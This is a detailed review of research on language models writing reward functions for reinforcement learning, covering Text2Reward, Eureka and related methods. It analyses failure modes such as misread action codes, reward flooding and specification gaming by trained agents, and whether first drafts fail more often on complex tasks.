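MiniGrid represents actions as numbers that are easy to misread. Action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward, whereas many other grid worlds use the first few numbers for compass directions. Wang and colleagues found generated functions that got the mapping wrong, and they added a warning about it to their revision prompt. If a function is meant to reward moving right but checks for action 1, it rewards the agent for spinning on the spot instead. The agent can do this forever, so this mistake can also cause flooding.

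Other functions used fields that the interface didn't document. If the code looks up a missing field directly, the program stops with an error and the model can try to fix it. But generated functions often include a default value for when a field is missing. A line such as `info.get("holding_key", False)` then returns False on every step without raising an error, and the agent never receives the bonus that depends on it. Automatic checks can also miss mistakes, because they can reject an action number that doesn't exist but not a valid number used for the wrong action.

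Faults that stop the program are common in first drafts and comparatively easy to repair. Xie and colleagues report that running the code and returning the errors to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) compared error rates across systems, with sixteen independent runs for each of the two that do not search. Text2Reward had the highest rate, and the faulty code often used undefined variables or ignored the required template. L2R (Language to Rewards) had the lowest rate. Its model only chooses coefficients for reward functions that people have already written.

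L2R's low error rate comes with less flexibility. When Xie and colleagues adapted its prompt to their own setting, it worked on only two of their tasks in ManiSkill2, a collection of robot manipulation tasks. It could not handle objects such as chairs, whose shape the simulator represents as a cloud of points.

*Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which applies reward writing to Minecraft, similarly distinguishes errors that stop the program from errors of meaning. In its first drafts, the language model got parameter formats and data types wrong, but it also ignored information specific to the game or misunderstood the task. A second language model reviews the code before it runs, because running the code cannot reveal a misunderstood task.

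Misreadings depend on the prompt more than the other faults do. Once the prompt described the interface completely, none of Wang and colleagues' functions failed the interface checks.

### Bonuses too weak to matter

A bonus can also be too small to make a difference. Wang and colleagues found this only rarely, and they say it is hard to distinguish from a failure of the learning algorithm.

A bonus must be reachable as well as the right size. A bonus of 0.3 for opening the door is large compared with a goal reward of 1, but it has no effect on an agent that never picks up the key. The fuller prompt in the study therefore requires conditions that are "reachable and non-negligible, but subordinate to task success". A first draft has to meet all three requirements without any evidence of what the agent can reach.

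Strengthening a weak bonus can also make it too strong. Doubling a per-step bonus of 0.006 raises it to 0.012, past the limit of 0.01 above which the agent earns more by not finishing. Doubling a one-time bonus of 0.1 carries little risk of this.

The evidence on how much weak bonuses matter is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues' system warns the model when both the average reward and the success rate are below 0.1. In reruns with three seeds, removing this warning cut success on DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 64% but raised it on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. With so few seeds and such noisy tasks, neither change is strong evidence of the warning's effect.

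### Stages added together

Robot tasks often have stages. To pick up a cube, a robot arm has to move to the cube, grasp it and lift it. A reward can make each stage conditional on the one before, or it can compute a term for every stage and add them all up. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's zero-shot code for lifting and picking up a cube added up all the terms without conditions. With one example reward in the prompt, the model used conditions to separate the stages, and the resulting policies did better. Asking for separate stages in the zero-shot prompt was not enough. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and thought that later models might succeed with that prompt.

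They do not explain in detail why adding the terms should hurt, but an invented example shows one way. Suppose a robot has to place a cube on another cube and let go. Four terms each give a reward of at most 1 per step, for the gripper being close to the cube, for holding it, for the cube being in place and for the gripper being open. A robot that holds the cube in place gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. If it lets go and moves away, it loses the reward for holding and part of the reward for being close, gains 1 for the open gripper and ends up with less than 3, so the best policy under this reward never lets go. Conditional code avoids this by giving a flat 3 once the cube is in place, plus 1 for the open gripper, so that letting go raises the reward from 3 to 4.

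This cannot be the whole explanation for failures on tasks with several stages. In Xie and colleagues' cube-stacking test, the first drafts of the reward code did not reliably solve the task, with or without an example.

### Terms that sound right

Someone who knows the environment well can see all the faults so far in the code. Yang and colleagues describe one that is harder to see, in which the model rewards a quantity that is clearly related to the task but doesn't lead to success.

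In one task used by Yang and colleagues, two simulated hands have to lift a pot. An unguided model may include a plausible reward term, the pot's upward speed. This speed fluctuates quickly as the fingers make and lose contact, and Yang and colleagues argue that the noise overwhelms the learning signal. They call the result optimization collapse, meaning that both the total reward and the success rate stay near zero throughout training.

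The theory of potential-based shaping supports their view that this case is a failure of learning. Vertical speed, counted as positive going up and negative going down, adds up over time to the net change in height. A bonus for this signed speed is therefore almost potential-based, with height as the potential, and should hardly change which policy is best. But if the code counts only upward movement, the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly by shaking the pot.

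In another task, the hands have to open a pair of scissors, and the model writes code that gives a reward when the scissors are open. The trained agent holds them slightly open and collects the reward at every step without finishing the task. This is specification gaming, in which the agent earns a high reward but fails the task. Reward flooding involves the same repeated reward, but the reward term here looks more reasonable because the goal is to open the scissors.

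Yang and colleagues also counted how often each problem occurred in rewards from Eureka and URDP across 20 two-handed tasks. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced URDP.

| System | Optimization collapse | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

Across both columns, almost a third of Eureka's reward functions and about a sixth of URDP's had one of the two problems. Both systems revise their rewards after seeing training results, so these are not zero-shot failure rates. First drafts presumably fail more often, but the table does not measure that. It also counts symptoms rather than causes, and a collapse can come from bad weights or a misread variable instead of a misleading term.

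The evidence about the cause is better for the pot and the scissors. Yang and colleagues trained agents on the original rewards and on versions without the suspect terms, and the agents trained without those terms did better.

Another experiment tested whether a language model can identify the misleading terms when asked. The method's causal map normally comes from thousands of training runs. When the model instead inferred the map from the task description and the list of observations, average success on six tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.09. This suggests that the model can't work out the causes from names and descriptions. But the result probably exaggerates how bad ordinary first drafts are, because the prompt tells the model to delete every term that the map doesn't link to success, so a wrong map would remove useful terms too.

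The 2025 paper on URDP shares two authors with this one but gives a different explanation for the failures. It claims that language models already choose reward terms better than people do and struggle mainly with the numerical weights. URDP also treats a term as more reliable if it appears in many independent drafts. That may catch a term the model included arbitrarily, but it would not catch the scissors problem, because rewarding the scissors for being open is the obvious idea and would probably appear in almost every draft.

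### Why complexity should make this worse

Both diagnoses imply that reward code written without feedback is more likely to fail on complex tasks, which usually need more terms and therefore more weights. The argument for this is mostly based on reasoning rather than measurement.

The reward functions behind Yang and colleagues' causal map had between three and eight terms. If each term had an independent 90% chance of being sound, all of them would be sound in 73% of functions with three terms and 43% of functions with eight. The 90% is invented, and real faults are not independent. One bad term also doesn't always ruin a reward, as the draft with the bonus for holding the key shows. But it is hard to see how adding terms could make a function more likely to be wholly sound.

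The model must then set the weight of each reward term. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a function with k terms has k − 1 relative weights. If each relative weight has three plausible values, there are 9 combinations for three terms and 2,187 for eight.

While collecting data for their causal map, Yang and colleagues trained policies on rewards with the same four terms but different weights. They published a small sample of the results.

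| Holding | Grasping | Rotation | Position | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The best result is about two and a half times the worst, though only the weights on the terms differ. Raising the grasping weight from 0.15 to 0.50, with the other weights as in the top row, more than doubles the fitness. Raising the position weight from 0.2 to 0.5 seems to help slightly, and raising it further to 0.8 seems to hurt. The sample has no error bars, so the smaller differences could be noise. It still shows why guessing weights is difficult, because a model can't tell from a description of the task that 0.5 is better than 0.8. However, none of these weightings reduced fitness to zero, so poor weights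 on reasonable terms may cause a partial loss of fitness more often than a total one.

Weights matter more when the reward terms represent conflicting goals. *medR* (2026) tested this in medicine, where an agent learns treatment policies from patient records. Several language models wrote reward code from open-ended clinical prompts. The sepsis policy trained with GPT-5's code scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on a measure called competence. *medR* interprets the gap as a sign that the policy pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Its own potential-based reward design was more balanced, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the potential-based form, because the design also built in the qualities that the scores measure and the language models were given no such structure.

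More terms also give the agent more to exploit. Because the agent maximizes the total, a single term that heavily rewards the wrong behavior can be enough to mislead it, so the writer has to get every term right. Long tasks add to the problem even when every bonus is within the safe limit. In the formula for flooding, an agent that reaches the goal after t steps gains γᵗ(R − V) over one that wanders forever. Suppose the goal gives a reward of R = 0.9 and wandering is worth V = 0.5. The advantage of finishing is 0.22 when the goal is 60 steps away and 0.02 when it is 300 steps away. Finishing is still the best policy in the longer task, but an agent with noisy estimates may not be able to detect such a small advantage.

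A reward's effects are harder to predict before training when the task depends on physical contact. DoorKey has only a few rules, so a careful reader can work out on paper that the agent will circle. In the pot task, the result depends on when the fingers slip, how the pot tips, and which movements the learning algorithm happens to try first. The simulator computes the contacts as it runs, so the source code in the prompt gives the names of the positions and forces but not the values they will take once an agent starts to learn. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that variable names are not enough and that finding out which terms matter requires changing them and training again.

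A reasonable objection is that a task can be long or physically difficult and still have an obvious reward. In DoorKey, for example, the stages have to happen in a fixed order, and if the environment reports each one, it is easy to write safe one-time bonuses. If the argument is right, faults should increase with the number of interacting terms and depend less on the size of the robot or the length of the episode. The counts of collapse and gaming can't test this, because Yang and colleagues pooled them over all 20 tasks.

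### What reading the code cannot establish

Researchers have mostly read the code after seeing the agent fail, and it is easy to find a convincing fault when one already knows the outcome. For example, Xie and colleagues explain that, on a door-opening task, the reward written with an example did worse than the zero-shot one because it left out a key term, the change in the door's position. They also explain that it did better than the expert's reward because it left out the final stage of steadying the door. Both explanations may be correct, but a reader who saw only the code could not have predicted which omission would hurt and which would help.

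A list of faults found in failed rewards does not show how often those faults cause failure, because successful rewards may contain them too. If per-step bonuses appeared in half of the failed functions and half of the successful ones, the bonuses would not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues call their audit descriptive evidence only, and they warn that some of the faults may come from how the reward interacts with PPO, the only learning algorithm they used.

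Their automatic version of the diagnosis can easily be wrong. It warns of possible reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. An agent walking in circles can meet both conditions, but so can one that has learned the early stages of a task and hasn't yet reached the end. When they removed the warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, again with three seeds. They concluded that the warning had been triggering unnecessary revisions to rewards that were working.

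Comparing a first draft with its revision does not isolate the fault either, because the model usually changes several things at once. When the model revised the draft that rewarded holding the key, it removed that bonus but also added one for exploring new parts of the grid. Success in the next trial rose from 29% to 67%, and either change could be responsible. A cleaner test would be to delete only the suspect line and train again with the same seeds. Yang and colleagues come closest to this with their comparisons for the pot and the scissors, but they chose those cases to illustrate the problem.

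## The first comparisons, 2023 to 2024: zero-shot, few-shot and iterated rewards

Researchers were already making both parts of the claim, about complexity and about familiarity, in 2023, in experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) suggested the part about familiarity in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They expected GPT-3 to manage without examples when the objective was well known, because its training data probably covered it. They had GPT-3 judge an agent's behavior rather than write code. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) describes this as the first use of a large language model for designing rewards.

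To test this, they gave GPT-3 the four possible outcomes of a two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked which ones met a standard such as equality or the greatest total payoff. The prompt defined the standard, and the researchers had tuned its wording on one of the four games. For more personal objectives, such as how low an offer someone would reject, they gave GPT-3 examples. The experiments used zero-shot prompts only for well-known objectives, so they can't show whether zero-shot judgement gets worse on unfamiliar ones.

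In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Yu and colleagues came closer to having a model write reward code. In their system, L2R, the model fills in reward templates written by people, and a planner then searches for movements that score well, so no policy has to be trained. They report that L2R reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand, while a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills handled 50%.

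L2R did much worse when Ma and colleagues rebuilt it for their own robots and replaced the planner with reinforcement learning. One reward function for the running humanoid only set targets for torso height, speed and heading, and it had a human-normalised score of 0. L2R performed about as well as other methods on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on robots with many joints. This gap may be due to the template rather than the complexity of the tasks, because the model could only use the terms in the template.

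### Text2Reward: one reward from GPT-4

Xie and colleagues' method, Text2Reward, has GPT-4 write the whole reward function. They tested it on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from Meta-World, a similar collection, and on six movement tasks for the simulated robots Hopper and Ant.

The zero-shot prompt for ManiSkill2 contained no example rewards, but it listed the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, a penalty for large actions, and optional constraints. It also recommended separate stages, described useful functions and asked GPT-4 to think step by step. A model given only the task and the interface might have done worse.

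GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the expert-written ones in final success and speed of learning on 13 of the 17 manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm's settings to the expert rewards and used the same settings for GPT-4's, which if anything favors the experts. They used only zero-shot rewards on Meta-World, but both zero-shot and few-shot rewards on ManiSkill2. The count of 13 combines these results, so it is not a zero-shot success rate.

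The rewards for the six movement tasks were all written zero-shot, and the trained policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of trials. These tasks had no expert reward for comparison, so the researchers judged success themselves by watching videos. A high score can make a reward function look better than it is. The policy for Hopper's back flip scored 100%, but the flipping term in its published reward function uses the absolute speed of rotation, so it rewards a forward flip as much as a backward one.

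Xie and colleagues also checked 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot functions by hand, before GPT-4 had seen any error messages.

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Used an attribute of the wrong class | 6% | 4% |
| Invented an attribute | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong syntax or array shape | 3% | 3% |
| Used the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Ran correctly | 87% | 90% |

The difference of three percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the example helped, it did so mostly by changing what the code rewarded.

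### What one example changed

The few-shot prompt added one expert-written reward from another task. Xie and colleagues say this generally helped, but not on every ManiSkill2 task. They published learning curves rather than final success rates, so the comparisons below have no exact figures.

| Task | Better reward | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | Few-shot | Clearer stages in the code |
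| Pick Cube | Few-shot | Also beat the expert's reward |
| Push Chair | Few-shot | Zero-shot could not solve it reliably |
| Turn Faucet | Zero-shot | Allowed the robot to push with one side of the gripper |
| Open Cabinet Door | Zero-shot | Few-shot still beat the expert's reward |
| Stack Cube | Neither was reliable | Improved with human feedback |

The published code suggests that GPT-4 copied a good deal from its example. In the two cube tasks, the reward for success and the bonus for gripping the cube have these values:

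| Reward function | Success | Grip |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's, Lift Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4's with an example, Pick Cube | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert's, Pick Cube | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4's with an example, Lift Cube | 5 | 1 |

For each of the two cube tasks, Lift Cube and Pick Cube, GPT-4 appears to have adapted the expert's reward for the other. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's weights for Pick Cube differed from the expert's and worked better, which they took as a sign that language models can tune weights. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 copied the weights from the expert's reward for Lift Cube.

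Push Chair is the strongest evidence for giving an example, but its few-shot code closely resembles the expert's reward for the same task, which Xie and colleagues had removed from the library. Both functions subtract 0.2 times the chair's tilt, include the term 2 × exp(−10 × speed), and use the same two speed limits to test whether the chair has stopped. The example may have come from a closely related task, or GPT-4 may have seen the expert's code in training. Either way, the result doesn't show that an example from a less similar task would help as much.

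The same copying can explain why the example hurt performance on Turn Faucet. A robot has to grip a cube before lifting it, and GPT-4's few-shot code applied this requirement to the faucet, so it rewards turning the handle only while the robot grips it. But a robot can turn a faucet more easily by pushing the handle, which the zero-shot code also rewards because it doesn't require a grip.

The cabinet door result is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues blame a missing term for the door's position, but their published few-shot function includes a term for the door's distance from its target. The zero-shot function, oddly, gives a bonus of 1 whenever the handle is still, even if the robot hasn't touched it. Perhaps the published samples are not the functions used to produce the learning curves.

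### Whether Text2Reward did worse on harder tasks

In their appendix on prompts, Xie and colleagues write that "single-turn reward code generation may not work for some complex tasks". Their results give this some support. Zero-shot rewards were unreliable on Push Chair, which needs two arms on a moving base, and on Stack Cube, which needs the robot to reach, grasp, place and release. But they worked on the cabinet door task, which Xie and colleagues also count among the harder ones.

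A further experiment supports the claim more directly. Xie and colleagues removed the conditions from the expert rewards, so that each became a plain sum of terms, much like GPT-4's zero-shot code for the cubes. These sums did about as well as the zero-shot rewards on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, which the researchers call short and relatively simple. They failed on the two cabinet tasks and Push Chair. A person had chosen the terms, so a language model's choice of terms can't explain the failures. A structural weakness that does little harm on an easy task may therefore make the reward fail on a harder one.

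But the experts designed those terms to work with the conditions, so removing the conditions may do more damage than writing a plain sum from the start. GPT-4's published zero-shot function for the cabinet door is nearly a plain sum, and Xie and colleagues show a robot opening the door after training with a zero-shot reward.

Stack Cube shows that a reward can favor the right behavior without teaching it. One initial reward function gave at most 3 per step while the robot held the cube in place, but 5 once the robot had let go and the cube was still. Even so, the robot kept holding the cube after training. Someone who had seen only the video and the learning curve told GPT-4 that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a bonus for doing so. With two rounds of such feedback, the success rate of few-shot rewards rose from zero to about one. Zero-shot rewards improved less, but this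 comparison started from only three functions of each kind.

### Eureka: a search over rewards

Ma and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Xie and colleagues but gave it only general advice and extracts from the environment's code. Their 29 tasks cover ten kinds of robot. Eureka's search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes sixteen reward functions, and the system trains one policy on each that runs.
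2. The system picks the function whose policy has the highest fitness. It then lists the fitness and the value of each reward term at intervals during training, a summary that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection.
3. GPT-4 receives the winning function and the summary, and writes sixteen revisions.
4. The search runs for five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task.

The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the summary. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training.

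Besides winning or tying on 83% of tasks, Ma and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 52% over the human rewards. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few scores were extreme, such as 11.98 for one reward for opening the cabinet.

Su and colleagues, among others, cite these results as a zero-shot success, perhaps because Ma and colleagues praise GPT-4's "remarkable zero-shot generation" in their abstract. But for each task, GPT-4 writes up to 320 of the 400 reward functions after seeing training results, and the search keeps only the best of the 80 first drafts. The full procedure can take 11,600 training runs over 29 tasks. Ma and colleagues also warn that a first attempt may not run, or may be "quite sub-optimal" if it does.

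### First drafts against later rounds

Eureka's first round is better evidence about zero-shot writing than its headline result. On both collections of tasks, the best first-round rewards did worse on average than the human-written ones, though later rounds did better than the human-written ones. Except in one ablation, Ma and colleagues report the best of their five searches, so the first-round result is probably the best of 80 drafts for each task. A typical single draft would do even worse. The best first-round rewards did beat L2R's after both methods had tried the same number of functions, even though L2R's templates used parts of the human rewards.

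Ma and colleagues tested whether later rounds did better only because they gave GPT-4 more attempts. They had it write 32 reward functions without revising any. The best of these did worse than the best reward after two ordinary rounds, which also produce 32 functions. Extra attempts therefore don't account for the whole improvement.

They also tested how much detailed feedback helped. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness and not the values of the separate reward terms, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. It fell most for robots with many state dimensions, so detailed feedback seems to matter more on complex tasks. But GPT-4 received some feedback in both versions, so the experiment doesn't measure how the quality of zero-shot rewards changes with task complexity.

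On individual tasks, generated rewards don't always do worse as the number of state dimensions rises. The ShadowHand has the most state dimensions of the nine Isaac Gym tasks. In one search, its best first draft had a single term, which grows as the object in the hand gets closer to its target angle. That reward reached a fitness of 9.29, compared with an average of 8.56 for the human-written reward in *RF-Agent*'s later tests. The Humanoid has about half as many dimensions, but in another search its reward had reached only 4.37 after three rounds, compared with 5.89 for the human-written one. Ma and colleagues chose these searches to illustrate reward reflection, so the two results are not a fair sample. Still, the ShadowHand result shows that a good reward can take only a few lines even when the robot is very hard to control.

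Eureka's rewards correlate less with human ones on harder tasks, which is also difficult to interpret. Ma and colleagues think that human rewards for hard tasks leave more room for improvement. But the tasks with low correlations were less common in the research literature, so GPT-4 may have written rewards close to published ones for familiar tasks and more original ones for unfamiliar tasks. Since these rewards come from the search, their success doesn't show how good GPT-4's first attempts were on the less common tasks.

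### What improvement through iteration can prove

Eureka's improvement over five rounds shows that its first drafts could be improved, but not that first drafts get worse as tasks become more complex. If first drafts had a normalised score of 0.8 on every task and revised rewards scored 1.2, iteration would help a great deal even though first drafts were no worse on complex tasks. Ma and colleagues compare the first round with later ones only as averages over each collection, so their results can't rule this out.

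Even if revision helped more on harder tasks, that might be because the first drafts for easy tasks had less room to improve. In the pole-balancing task, fitness is how long the pole stays up. If the first policy keeps it up for the whole episode, revision can't raise the score.

Human-written rewards also improve with iteration. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the expert's reward for the Kettle task, one round of revision raised success from 11% to 91%. On a task where one hand throws an object to the other, success rose from 33% to 64%. Improvement through iteration therefore doesn't prove that language models can't write rewards for complex tasks, any more than it proves that experts can't.

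Experts rarely write a reward in one attempt. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. The human reward for one block-pushing task still contains terms that its writer had disabled. Researchers who compare a model's first draft with a reward like this are comparing one attempt with the result of several. A fairer test would also include a person's first attempt, but neither Xie and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues collected any.

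A poor result in an early round can also come from the training rather than the reward. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to write a reward for spinning a pen in a robot hand. A policy trained on spinning from the start never completed a cycle. When they first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, and then trained it to spin with the same reward, it completed many cycles in a row.

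## Tests on tasks of increasing difficulty

The 2023 experiments could not show whether first drafts get worse as tasks get harder. A better test would score single drafts on each task and compare them with a human-written reward. Wang and colleagues come closest to this.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten rewards for each of nine MiniGrid tasks and four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For comparison, people designed a reward for each task and tuned the sizes of its bonuses. The comparison favors the people because the model wrote each reward in one call from the basic prompt, with no tuning.

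### Nine grid worlds

Most of the MiniGrid tasks involve keys, doors or objects to pick up. LavaGap and FourRooms are simpler. In LavaGap the agent has to get through a gap in a strip of lava, and in FourRooms it has to find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms. The table lists the tasks from highest to lowest success rate under the hand-written reward. The gap in success rate is the hand-written rate minus the one-shot rate, in percentage points.

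| Task | Subgoals | No shaping | One-shot | Hand-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 3 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 41.7 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 3 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% | 14.6 |
| LavaGap | 2 | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% | 24.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 3 | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% | −2.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 4 | 0.1% | 15.8% | 18.9% | 3.1 |
| FourRooms | 1 | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% | −2.2 |
| ObstructedMaze | 4 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.5% | −0.9 |
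| BlockedUnlockPickup | 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | −0.5 |

Success with the one-shot rewards falls from 85% on the small DoorKey grid to 31% on KeyCorridor, 16% on UnlockPickup and under 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup. But the hand-written rewards also do badly on these harder tasks, so the decline alone doesn't show that complexity is a particular problem for language models. On the three tasks where the hand-written rewards did best, the one-shot rewards trail them by 27 points on average. On the other six, the average gap is about zero.

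This is partly arithmetic, since a reward can't trail by 40 points on a task where the hand-written one succeeds 7% of the time. The human-normalised score avoids that problem by dividing the model's improvement over the sparse reward by the human improvement. It is 0.57 on DoorKey-8×8, 0.84 on UnlockPickup, 1.11 on KeyCorridor and 1.15 on ObstructedMaze. On the other five tasks, the score means little because the hand-written reward barely improves on the sparse one or does worse. Across the four tasks where the score is meaningful, the model if anything does better relative to people on the harder ones, but only the DoorKey shortfall is clearly larger than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues chose twelve comparisons for statistical testing, none of them between one-shot and hand-written rewards.

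Hand-written rewards may be a poor standard on hard tasks. This seems true of KeyCorridor, where refined rewards do much better, reaching 86.7%. Measured against the best reward in the study, the model's first drafts fall short by 41.7 points on DoorKey-8×8, 55.5 on KeyCorridor and 8.5 on UnlockPickup, so the shortfall still doesn't increase steadily. No reward in the study works on BlockedUnlockPickup or MultiRoom, so those tasks can't show whether the model's rewards are bad.

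UnlockPickup and BlockedUnlockPickup both end with the agent picking up a box behind a locked door, but in the second a ball blocks the way. Adding the ball cuts the success rate from 15.8% to 0.7% with the one-shot reward and from 18.9% to 0.8% with the hand-written reward, a relative drop of about 96% in both cases. The extra stage seems to have made the task harder to learn without putting the model at a disadvantage, though a small disadvantage would be invisible with success rates this close to zero.

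The two DoorKey grids are better evidence for the claim. The hand-written reward solves both, while one-shot success falls from 85.3% on the small grid to 58.3% on the large one. That is roughly the difference between one or two failed functions in ten and four in ten, so the drop could be chance. Even if it is real, the model may not be writing worse rewards for the larger grid. On the small grid, agents can learn the task from the sparse reward alone, so they reach the goal often enough to learn despite some flaws in the shaping. On the large grid, they rarely reach the goal without help, so the same flaws can stop them from learning at all.

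### Subgoals, and tasks where shaping hurt

Success doesn't fall consistently as the number of subgoals increases. One-shot success averages 10% on the MiniGrid tasks with one subgoal, 38% on the task with two, 58% on the tasks with three and 8% on the tasks with four. Scores are low on all three tasks with four subgoals, which fits the claim, but the hand-written rewards also score low on these tasks.

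Wang and colleagues' subgoal counts are questionable. They describe three steps for UnlockPickup (key, door, box) and four for BlockedUnlockPickup (ball, key, door, box), yet they give both tasks four subgoals.

The agent did worse with the model's reward than without it on LavaGap, FourRooms and the small DoorKey grid. The sparse reward already works fairly often on all three tasks, so shaping has less to add and can still do harm. On LavaGap, the model's rewards cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, while the hand-written reward barely changed it, so the harm there is specific to the model's rewards. A per-step penalty could have encouraged the agent to enter the lava, but nobody has tested that explanation on these reward functions.

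On FourRooms, the hand-written reward hurt even more than the model's. The task has no key or door, so there is no natural event to reward before the agent reaches the goal. The reward code also has no field for the goal's position. A person or model trying to reward progress may therefore have to reward something like exploration, which doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to the goal. Although FourRooms has only one subgoal and can be described in a sentence, it may be one of the harder tasks here to write a useful reward for.

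Some of the low scores also depend on when training stopped. Wang and colleagues repeated the one-shot condition with 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. Success on DoorKey-8×8 stayed at about 58%, so longer training did not help the failed rewards. On KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, which suggests that some rewards that seemed to fail only needed more training, although results on this task vary a lot between runs. They did not train the hand-written rewards' agents for the extra episodes, so it isn't known whether those would have improved as much.

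### Robot arms and running robots

Two of the MuJoCo tasks, Reacher and FetchReach, are useful to compare because they need almost the same reward. In both, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target, but the arm has two joints in Reacher and seven in FetchReach. Either arm succeeds if its tip gets within 0.05 of the target, and the reward code can read that distance directly.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Hand-written |
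|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

On Reacher, the one-shot rewards have the highest average of any method in the study, and their lead over no shaping remains significant after correction for multiple tests. On FetchReach they hardly help, even though agents there trained for three times as many episodes. Success with the one-shot rewards drops from 77% to 7.5% as the arm becomes more complex, and success with the hand-written rewards drops by about as much. The tasks differ mostly in how hard the arm is to control, but a researcher who measured only the one-shot rewards could easily have blamed the language model for the drop.

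The other two tasks involve running robots and are scored by return. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gets a return of 2,190 with one-shot rewards, 1,864 with the simulator's default reward and 2,287 with the hand-written one. Hopper's returns, in the same order, are 485, 453 and 462. The differences between one-shot and default rewards are not statistically significant. Both default rewards are detailed functions written by people, so matching them on a first attempt is a respectable result. The evidence is weak, though, because Hopper was still improving when training stopped, and training may have been too short to reveal which reward was better.

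### Six tasks for two robot hands

Yang and colleagues report much worse results from unaided drafts. In their zero-shot baseline, DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model than Haiku, receives the environment's source code and a task description and writes sixteen candidate reward functions. They tested the baseline on six tasks for a pair of simulated hands, including lifting a pot by its handles, pouring from a kettle, and throwing two objects from hand to hand at once. Its success rate is near zero on the pot and kettle tasks. Yang and colleagues say it does worst on dynamic or long-horizon tasks.

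The six tasks are new to the causal map but not necessarily to the language model, so the failures are not good evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

The failures can be attributed to the rewards more confidently than most. With the causal map in its prompt, the same model writes rewards that reach 87% on the pot and 88% on the kettle, so both tasks are learnable with the same training. Rewards written this way reach only 65% on a task where two side-by-side hands pass an object between them, so the pot and the kettle are not the hardest of the six tasks to learn once the reward is good.

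It is less clear how bad a typical draft was, because the description of the experiment leaves open whether each success rate is the best of the sixteen candidates or their average. Even if the average was near zero, one candidate could have worked.

The experiment also has no human-written reward for comparison, which matters for the kettle task. When Ma and colleagues trained an agent on the expert's reward for that task, it succeeded 11% of the time. The two studies may have trained their agents differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that the unaided model's kettle reward was about as poor as the one written by the specialists who designed the benchmark. As on BlockedUnlockPickup, a score near zero looks less like a weakness of language models when compared with a person's score.

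Yang and colleagues' second test measures the rewards' pairwise accuracy on recordings of a physical robot, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Unaided model | With the causal map |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lifting a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Opening scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |
| Average | 53.9% | 96.5% |

The average for random rewards would have a standard error of about 5 points, so 53.9% is indistinguishable from guessing. The high scores in the last column show that the recordings contained enough information to separate success from failure.

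This is a poor result for zero-shot writing, but it doesn't fit the pattern predicted by the claim about complexity. Picking up a cube is about the simplest thing researchers ask a robot arm to do, and the unaided model barely beat chance on it. The model did slightly better on this task than on the other two, but the difference is small enough to be luck. If the rewards also fail on the simplest task, complexity can't be the main reason they fail.

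Yang and colleagues compare the unaided model with a remedy of their own, as do Wang and colleagues. Researchers who choose the prompt for a baseline they hope to beat have little reason to improve it. Wang and colleagues' revision prompt, for example, included warnings about common faults that the one-shot prompt lacked, and they acknowledge that their main comparison therefore mixes the effect of the warnings with the effect of feedback. Yang and colleagues tried other language models, but only to check that their own method still worked. With a fuller prompt, or with a stronger model, unaided reward writing might have done better on some of these tasks.

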